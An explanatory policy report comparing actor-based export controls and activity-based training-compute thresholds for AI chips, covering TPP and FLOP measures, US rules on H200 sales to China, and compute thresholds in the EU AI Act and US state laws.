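# Actor-based and activity-based controls on AI compute

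## The two kinds of control and how computing power is measured

Developers build the most capable AI models by running very large numbers of specialised chips together for weeks or months. "Compute" means this computing power and also the chips that supply it. Governments can control it in two broad ways. They can decide who may obtain the chips, which is mostly what United States export controls do, or they can regulate how much computing anyone puts into a model. European Union law imposes duties when the amount is large, and several proposals would go further and set a hard limit. The same data centre can be lawful under one approach and forbidden under the other, although the two are easy to confuse because they deal with the same hardware and often use similar numbers.

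### Why compute can be governed

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs a physical site that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply a chip and nobody can copy one the way they copy a file. It is also quantifiable, because engineers can count operations. Controls on who may buy chips rely mainly on excludability, while limits on the amount of computing rely on quantifiability.

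Compute is also easier to control because few companies make the chips. Nvidia, a US firm, dominates the market, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates its leading designs. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) put China's output of AI chips at 1–4% of US production in 2025. The chips are also concentrated in a few places. In June 2025 the Colossus site of xAI, a US developer, held 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 50,000 of the related H200 and 30,000 of the newer GB200, and a fleet that size is hard to hide. However, Ansari expects chipmaking to become less concentrated over time, and notes that power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from climate simulation.

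AI developers use chips for both training and inference. In training, a developer exposes a model, which is a huge set of adjustable numbers, to data and changes the numbers until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. According to the Institute for Progress, calculation speed usually limits training, while the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory usually limits inference, so a chip can be mediocre at one and good at the other. But the two now overlap. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* describes inference as now central to training and improving models, which complicates any rule that counts only training.

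### FLOP and TPP

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Developers state the size of a training run in total FLOP, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the difference in *Training Compute Thresholds* with Nvidia's A100, an older chip that performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. One A100 running for a week completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that recurs in laws and proposals, would take 10,000 A100s about a year at full speed.

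US export rules use a measure of speed, total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets conventionally count each step as two operations, as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains. That document comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these rules. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. In practice, TPP is the data-sheet speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length.

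The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16 = 15,824). At 8 bits it runs about twice as fast, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP stays about the same. The H200 uses the same logic die with more and better memory, so its TPP should be about the same as the H100's, and *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives it as 15,840. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts, excluding the higher speeds that some chips reach on "sparse" data, in which many of the numbers are zero.

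The main US control threshold is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. Lower thresholds of 2,400 and 1,600 apply to chips with high processing power per unit of silicon area. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs. Exporters must state this total in licence applications for AI hardware, according to a regulation reprinted by CustomsMobile, a trade-compliance website. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 1.6 billion.

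That figure describes what the cluster can do in a second. How many FLOP the owner uses to train a model also depends on how long the chips run and how close they get to peak speed. Assuming they average a reasonable 40% of peak, 100,000 H100s would complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month, and 10,000 would need about ten months. So a limit on TPP is at best an indirect limit on training.

The bit length can also determine whether a legal duty applies. Ansari recounts that US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties for clusters with fast networking and speeds above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s falls just short of that speed at 16 bits but reaches nearly double it at 8 bits. TPP avoids this ambiguity by including the bit length in the measure.

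### The parts of a compute rule

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for exports of civilian and dual-use goods, start from permission: under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, a transaction needs no licence unless some provision requires one. To find out whether one does, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* directs the exporter to five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do (financing a weapons project, for example). For compute rules, the last of these matters less than quantity. The parts to look for are therefore these:

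- **Item:** the chip or computer, usually described by TPP and sometimes by memory speed.
- **Destination:** the country where the item will finally go.
- **End user:** the person or company that will finally use it.
- **End use:** what they will finally use it for. A university is an end user, and training a language model is an end use.
- **Quantity:** how many chips or how much aggregate TPP someone may acquire, or how many FLOP they may spend.

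A January 2026 rule combines most of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial, under which officials normally refuse a licence, to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,840 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B300 exceeds the TPP limit, with roughly three and a half times the H200's TPP. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, adds that even eligible chips don't get case-by-case review if the end user or end use is restricted, and that other conditions apply.

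The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* limits the quantity of computing power exported. Its February 2025 text allowed exporters to send a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Although that is a small number of chips compared with Colossus, running them for a year at 40% of peak would complete about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the amount at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

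### Actor-based and activity-based controls

A control is **actor-based** if its application depends on who receives or uses the compute, whether that is a country, a company or a named person. A control is **activity-based** if its application depends on what someone does with compute and how much they use, whoever they are. A rule is at least partly actor-based if changing the owner's nationality would change the legal outcome for the same chips and the same work.

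A control's legal label is a poor guide to whether it is actor-based or activity-based. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced what it called an end-use control on items intended for a supercomputer, but the control covered only supercomputers in China or destined for it. The Bureau acknowledges that many of its end-use controls also name destinations or groups of countries, which means they restrict an activity only for some actors.

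The term "entity-based regulation" can also be confusing. In domestic AI law, it means rules for large developers of any nationality, as opposed to rules for particular models. It doesn't refer to country lists or bans on named foreign companies, though these also target entities.

Activity-based controls come in two strengths. A **threshold trigger** is an amount of compute above which duties such as reporting or testing begin, though the developer may still carry out the run. The EU, for example, sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, but they think compute is too crude a proxy for risk to determine by itself which safeguards a model finally needs. A **compute cap** is an amount that developers may not exceed, or may exceed only with a licence. Ansari describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for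 chips that would stop working after a set number of operations. The same figure, say 10^26 FLOP, could serve as either a trigger or a cap, depending on what happens to a developer who crosses it.

### Two purposes

People who favour controls on compute have at least two aims. One is to reduce **catastrophic AI risk**, the chance of mass harm from advanced AI through loss of control, misuse, accident, war or seizure of power. Another is **strategic denial**, which means keeping a capability from a rival state to preserve an advantage over it. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023 that its revisions would further restrict China's ability to obtain technologies for modernising its military.

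The two aims call for different measures of success. The natural measure for strategic denial is the ratio of American to Chinese compute. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced AI compute as China in 2026 if no chips reached China by export or smuggling, and that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the advantage to less than seven times. A policy that doubled both countries' compute would not change that ratio, but someone worried about catastrophe would probably object to it because both countries would have more compute available for dangerous training runs. A cap that slowed every developer equally might lower the risk of catastrophe without increasing the American lead, and might even shrink it.

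Actor-based rules are often used for denial and activity-based rules for safety, but either kind can serve either purpose. An actor-based rule that keeps chips from a reckless developer could reduce catastrophic risk, and a government could set an activity-based cap at a level that in practice binds only its rivals. A rule's purpose and its design therefore need separate examination.

### One cluster, four owners

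Suppose someone plans a cluster of 100,000 H100s in the United Arab Emirates to train a model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. The owner could be a US laboratory, a company from an allied state, a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company, or an unknown start-up, but the chips, location and plan are the same in each case.

The actor-based column uses the 2023 export rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips to a wide set of countries, including the Emirates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a presumption of approval for destinations outside Macau and Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations that includes China. Under a **headquarters test**, the presumption did not cover companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or companies with an ultimate parent based there. BIS has since changed parts of its policy, but the design is still a clear example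 of actor-based control. The other two columns are hypothetical rules that apply to everyone.

| Owner | 2023 export rule with headquarters test | Threshold trigger at 10^26 FLOP | Compute cap at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory | Licence, presumption of approval | Report and test, then train | No run, or only with a licence |
| Allied company | Licence, presumption of approval | Report and test, then train | No run, or only with a licence |
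| Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | Licence, presumption of denial | Report and test, then train | No run, or only with a licence |
| Unknown start-up | Depends on who ultimately owns it | Report and test, then train | No run, or only with a licence |

The two controls differ most clearly for the US laboratory. Under the export rule, it will probably get its chips, and it would not need an export licence if it built the cluster at home. The rule does not limit the size of its training run. Under the cap, the laboratory would have to shrink the run or persuade a regulator to license it.

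The positions reverse for the Chinese subsidiary. A rule based only on destination would treat it like any other buyer in the Emirates. Because the rule also refers to the ultimate parent, the company can expect a refusal even if it proposes careful testing or a run a hundred times smaller. Neither the trigger nor the cap would affect the smaller run.

Actor-based rules are difficult to apply to start-ups. Officials must find out who owns a start-up before they know which presumption applies, and a list of named companies doesn't help with a firm that has no record. An activity-based rule doesn't depend on the firm's ownership or history, but enforcing it requires knowing how many FLOP the firm is using, which sales records don't show.

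None of the four has to own the chips, either. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that export controls do not stop users in a restricted country from renting chips in a data centre elsewhere, as long as the users are not themselves under sanctions. Using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, without owning them, is called remote access. For export controls, renting raises a new question about who counts as the recipient. A cap on training would apply in the same way whether the developer bought or rented the chips.

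## The case for controlling who may obtain chips

Supporters of the 2023 export rule support refusing chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, however small or careful its planned training run. They argue that compute determines how capable a country's AI can become, that more capable AI strengthens its armed forces and intelligence services, and that the United States should therefore limit its rivals' access to compute. A buyer's plans matter little to this argument because the buyer's government could later put the chips or the models to military use.

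### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, set out the reasoning at a technology summit in September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the first chip rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he called computing (including chips and AI), biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers". He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Under this standard, an improvement in American chips is no longer a reason to let China buy older ones, as it was under the sliding scale.

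Sullivan cited Russia, which he said had been forced by allied export controls to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time as well as prevent it from acquiring new technology. This is reasonable evidence that an army suffers when it cannot buy components. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI chips sit in data centres and help an army only if someone uses them to build a model the army finds useful.

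Supporters of these controls must also explain why a Chinese online retailer or search company should be refused chips. If officials could reliably separate civilian from military use, a ban on sales to the Chinese army and its suppliers would be enough. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan writes that China has no meaningful separation between the two, so civilian breakthroughs flow directly to the security services. Readers who accept this claim have grounds for a rule based on nationality, while those who think it only partly true have grounds for a narrower rule.

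The stated aims of the chip rules are close to Sullivan's. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), a law-firm summary, describes the October 2022 rules as an attempt to stop China from acquiring semiconductor and supercomputer items that could help modernise its military. A year later BIS tightened the rules to close loopholes and make the controls last.

The argument still has many supporters in both parties in Congress. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reported on a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in January 2026. Lawmakers and expert witnesses there doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned that more American chips could greatly strengthen China's AI and military. A week later the committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licences for certain chip exports, according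 to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Some supporters also make a separate argument, that a US lead would allow more time to make advanced AI safe.

A group of Democratic senators has made a broader case against chip sales. According to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*, they object that the chips could help China's military, make its cyberattacks on the United States more effective, and strengthen its economy and manufacturing. The economic objection goes well beyond the aims of the 2022 controls. If a stronger Chinese economy is itself a harm, then almost any productive use of AI in China counts against a sale, even if the buyer proves it is a civilian company.

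### How the rules treat a chip order

If a private cloud company in Shanghai orders 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, the exporter must answer several questions to find out whether it needs a licence and how likely it is to get one.

To control who may obtain these chips, US rules must cover goods made abroad, since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Under the **foreign direct product rule**, a foreign-made item broadly falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. One version of the rule covers advanced chips. Because leading chip factories depend on American software and tools, the United States can restrict even chips that no American company designed. The October 2023 rules, for instance, restricted what foundries anywhere in the world could send to certain Chinese companies.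 In May 2025 BIS warned that even using Ascend AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei "risks violating" US rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

Next, the exporter classifies the chip by performance. BIS gives controlled items a classification number, and advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. The H200 clearly belongs there, since its TPP is more than three times the main threshold. Other chips have been harder to classify because manufacturers design them to fit under the limits. The 2022 rule considered how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so a manufacturer could avoid the controls by slowing those connections while keeping most of the chip's processing speed. In 2023 BIS replaced that criterion with performance density, which is processing power per unit of silicon area, and required exporters to notify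 it before selling some chips that fell just short of the limits.

The new test covered Nvidia's H800, which the company had been selling in China. Nvidia responded with a slower chip, the H20. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025) reports that the H100 is 3.3 to 6.69 times as fast as the H20, depending on the number format. The article still describes the H20 as a great success in China, where it outperformed almost everything local companies could make in volume.

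The next factor is the destination. China is in Country Group D:5, so the Shanghai order needs a licence, as do orders from many other countries. In 2023 BIS extended the requirement to 43 countries, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, because it was concerned that Chinese buyers were getting chips through intermediaries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 covered countries before November 2026, when BIS added five more.

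Germany is not in those country groups, so a German company could normally order the same 10,000 chips for a data centre in Frankfurt without a licence. But if the Shanghai company owned the German one, the exporter would need a licence, because the headquarters test applies worldwide. The test did not stop the company from renting someone else's chips in Frankfurt. BIS addressed this gap for large amounts of compute in November 2026.

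### Named companies and their subsidiaries

The exporter also has to check the **Entity List**, a US list of foreign parties. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS often refuses. Officials add a company because of what they believe it has done or might do, such as supplying an army, so the list can restrict one firm without restricting others in the same country. In October 2023 BIS added 13 entities for their work on chips and AI.

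Refusal is likely for a company on the list, but it is not automatic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) describes its general policy as a presumption of denial and adds that exporters can always apply. The approval rate can still be high. CNA's *Biden official grilled over $23 billion in tech licenses* (2023) reported figures from Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to those figures, the Commerce Department approved more than $23 billion of licences for Chinese companies on the list in the first quarter of 2022 and denied only 8% of requests. Huawei had a special policy, under which it could receive 4G chips but not 5G ones. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat on the committee, pointed out that the totals don't describe individual transactions, so they can't be used to work out how much advanced technology the companies got. The figures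 also predate the chip rules.

A list of names can also miss companies that listed parties own. Traditionally, a separate subsidiary escaped the restrictions unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had listed it too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which lawyers call the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least half. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes are added together, so the restrictions apply to a company if one listed party owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. The rule also covers ownership through intermediate companies. But the test is based only on ownership, so a listed company that controls another firm's board with a 40% stake doesn't trigger it.

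The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it for a year six weeks later (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). In November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the suspension and its extension to a trade truce in which China agreed to suspend export restrictions on rare earth minerals. If the denial argument is right, the ownership gap is as dangerous during a truce as at any other time. The suspension therefore suggests that the United States also uses chip controls in bargaining, and a rule that governments can trade away is a less dependable barrier than its text implies.

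If a listed company owned 60% of the Shanghai company, the Affiliates Rule would bring the Shanghai company under the same restrictions as its owner. While the rule is suspended, ownership alone doesn't have that effect.

### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

When an exporter needs a licence, whether it gets one depends on the licence review policy. For most advanced chips going to China, the policy is a presumption of denial, but the H200 has been an exception since January 2026. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government (JD Supra, 2026).

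The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out this decision. The H200 is within the rule's speed and memory limits, so the Shanghai order can qualify for case-by-case review, but this review is available only for exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. A shipment straight from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial, so the chips have to travel through the United States. The German subsidiary also faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. This is hard to reconcile with the denial argument, because the Chinese government surely has more power over a data centre in Shanghai than over one in Frankfurt.

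The rule also limits volume. The aggregate TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the aggregate TPP of that product shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The count starts with the product's first shipment to commercial customers in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, for example, the ceiling for China and Macau would be 500,000. BIS says the conditions should keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This is a form of strategic denial, but a much looser one than Sullivan's, because it lets China gain a large amount of compute as long as the United States has more.

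To protect American customers, the exporter must also certify that sales to China won't delay any US order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for the United States.

The conditions on buyers aim to keep the chips away from the Chinese military:

- The chips may not go to military or weapons end uses, or to military end users, and no party on the Entity List may take part in the sale.
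- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must send BIS a description of the screening and of the site's physical security.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including users elsewhere whose parent companies come from them.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them, meaning the models' adjustable numbers, to customers whom the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.

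Finally, an independent US laboratory must confirm the chips' performance before they leave the country, though it may test only a sample from each batch. The laboratory can establish that the chips are H200s, but no independent body has to check how the buyer uses them. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the exporter's certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. Much of the information still originates with the Chinese buyer, which has an interest in getting its licence.

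### What Chinese buyers did next

Nvidia planned to send 40,000 to 80,000 H200s to China before the 2026 Lunar New Year, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). But on 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia hadn't sold any, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, about ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but no one had yet received a delivery, according to sources cited in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

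The January rule doesn't limit the size of a training run. At 40% of peak speed, a single approved buyer with 75,000 H200s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run, the kind that activity-based rules cover, in about 39 days.

The delay came largely from Beijing. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) says Chinese officials reportedly told some companies in January that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* (2026) mentions another reported worry, that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities because they pass through US territory. If Beijing did have this worry, then routing the chips through the US, which lets Washington test them and collect its 25%, also made them less attractive to Beijing.

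China later let some chips in. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It then told investors on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Around the same time, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each.

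The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. CNA's prices imply that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China in late 2025. At that price, $2.4 billion buys around 64,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the stockpile is smaller than reported.

On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published official licensing records from December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had applied to send 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,000, The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported. Tencent's share was 150,000, twice the limit the sources had described in May. Alibaba's was 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies it believes the Chinese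 military backs, so being listed evidently didn't rule out a licence. The records don't establish how many of the chips reached China.

### Whether denial speeds up Chinese chipmaking

Many critics of the controls want the United States to lead as much as Sullivan does, but think that denying China chips will shrink the lead. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, which can use the revenue and experience to make better chips. The buyer's engineers also get used to software other than CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and may not switch back. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the United States benefits when AI systems around the world run on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the January rule in similar terms, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem"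 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

Some evidence supports this view. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies worked harder on their own AI chips after 2022 and that Huawei's Ascend 910C made significant progress in training and inference, though it still trailed Nvidia's products. US officials apparently came to hope that H200 sales would slow this effort while the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed out of China's reach. Nvidia has also lost a lot of business. Before the controls tightened, it held about 95% of China's advanced chip market and earned 13% of its revenue there, according to Khaleej Times, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, valued the country's AI market at $50 billion for 2026.

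Beijing's behaviour suggests that it takes the same view of imports. Its officials considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200, and by July they reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and to favour Chinese processors for inference. Such measures make sense if unrestricted imports would take customers from Chinese manufacturers. But they weaken the case for selling. Imports can slow Chinese chipmaking only if China buys enough of them, and its government has limited purchases to prevent that slowdown.

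Defenders of the controls reply that China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington does. Semafor's *China encourages AI companies to buy domestic chips* (2025) reported that China had added domestic AI chips to an approved list for public-sector buyers, and that the list was circulating before Trump allowed the H200 sales. Defenders also argue that China is far behind. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, estimated that China's leading manufacturer would produce about 200,000 Ascend 910B processors in 2025, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. The Chinese figure is about 1.4% of the American one, within the Institute for Progress' range of 1–4% for China's output relative to US production. The estimate is rough because it assumes that Chinese production didn't grow from the previous year, but it would have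 to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion that China is far behind.

Market evidence also shows that Chinese suppliers were not meeting demand. By October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering eight-chip H200 servers for about three times what they had cost a year earlier, and CNA reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow. Beijing caused some of that shortage, so not all of it counts as a success for US controls.

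Moolenaar has also proposed a compromise that would set the limit just above the best chip China can make in quantity and raise it as Chinese chips improve. American companies could then compete with Huawei for Chinese customers without giving them much that they couldn't already get at home. This would bring back a sliding scale, but tie it to China's progress instead of America's, as the old one was. Officials would need to keep an accurate estimate of Chinese production, which Chinese companies would have strong reasons to obscure.

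Lost sales to China are a weaker objection while Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes, because the chips can go to other customers. The H200 was scarce in December 2025 because Nvidia had moved production towards newer chips. According to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), shipments to China had recently made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The loss would become more serious if demand elsewhere fell.

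The disagreement over denying chips to China is largely about timescale. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips in six months, more than four times what Moolenaar expected China to produce in all of 2025, so denial can substantially reduce China's compute over the next few years. Over ten or fifteen years, however, steady demand from customers with no other supplier could help Chinese manufacturers catch up, and the United States would then have lost the market and much of its influence over who gets chips. Someone who expects AI to decide the military balance by 2030 has good reason to accept that risk. The case for denial is much weaker for someone who expects a long contest, particularly as nobody has yet measured how much of Huawei's progress the controls caused.

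## Training-compute thresholds in present law

None of the laws examined from the European Union, the US federal government and three US states limits how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. The laws that contain a compute figure use it to determine when reports, tests or safety plans are required. A Chinese company that used its approved H200s for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore break no American or European limit on the size of training runs.

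The closest thing to a cap is a recommendation in a November 2026 report to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The report proposed giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This power would restrict a kind of research, whatever the size of the training run. It also needs the legislature's approval, although *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start on the recommendations in January. Several bills in Congress would create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none has become law (Tam, *United States*).

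| Law | Compute threshold | What counts | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second | Operations used to train the model | Report training plans, security measures and test results; report large clusters | None in the order itself | October 2023 |
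| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and similar work before release | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes | All: transparency and incident reports. Revenue above $500 million: also a safety framework and risk assessments | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | January 2026 |
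| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Original run and later training or fine-tuning | Close to California's, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Definition modelled on California's | Close to California's, plus yearly independent audits | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

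### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the 10^26 figure that all three states later adopted. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the federal government about their training runs, who held the model's weights, and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

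The lower figure for biological models reflected a worry that a fairly small model trained on genetic or protein sequences might help someone design a pathogen. Only 100 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could complete a 10^23 FLOP training run in about a month.

The cluster threshold let officials learn who had the means to train a large model, before anyone reported a training run. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, before the Commerce Department issued a final rule on the reporting duties.

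### The European presumption

The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has high impact capabilities, but crossing the threshold doesn't settle the model's status.

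A provider can contest that presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, based on criteria that include its number of parameters and the size of its data set. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore avoids the presumption but might still have to meet the duties. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar role for compute, as an initial filter.

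The Commission can change the EU's threshold on its own through a delegated act. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its provider must meet the duties in the table. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the Act's strongest power over such a model, but it applies to what the provider puts on the market and sets no ceiling on training.

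### What developers have to count

A developer's compute total can differ between EU and California law. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111* includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model produces for use in training. The California statute, in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and later modifications but doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for training and another 3 × 10^25 to generate the data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU method but probably 8 × 10^25 under California's, which would leave the model outside SB 53, though a court could read "training run" more broadly.

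Distillation raises a similar problem, because a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs can inherit abilities that took far more compute to create. The EU guidelines count the original model's compute when determining whether a distilled model is general-purpose. New York's original act also covered distilled models, according to the National Law Review. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California on which models are covered. California's definition has no provision on distillation.

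SB 53 is clearer about a firm that slightly modifies another company's very large model. It defines a "frontier developer" by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so using 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune another company's 10^26 FLOP model shouldn't make a firm a frontier developer.

### The three state laws

California's law distinguishes "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, from other developers that cross the 10^26 threshold. These smaller developers have few duties. When they release a model, they must publish a transparency report with details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent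 danger of death or serious injury. They also may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers.

A large developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased weights. It must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. SB 53 doesn't set a safety standard for the framework. A company that promises in its framework to pause training at some level of danger must keep that promise, but it can choose not to make one. It can also amend the framework later if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

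The difference is greatest for models a developer never releases. A small firm could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, use it only internally and never have to publish a transparency report, since that duty begins with release to third parties. It would still have to report incidents, but most of the incidents the law defines involve actual harm.

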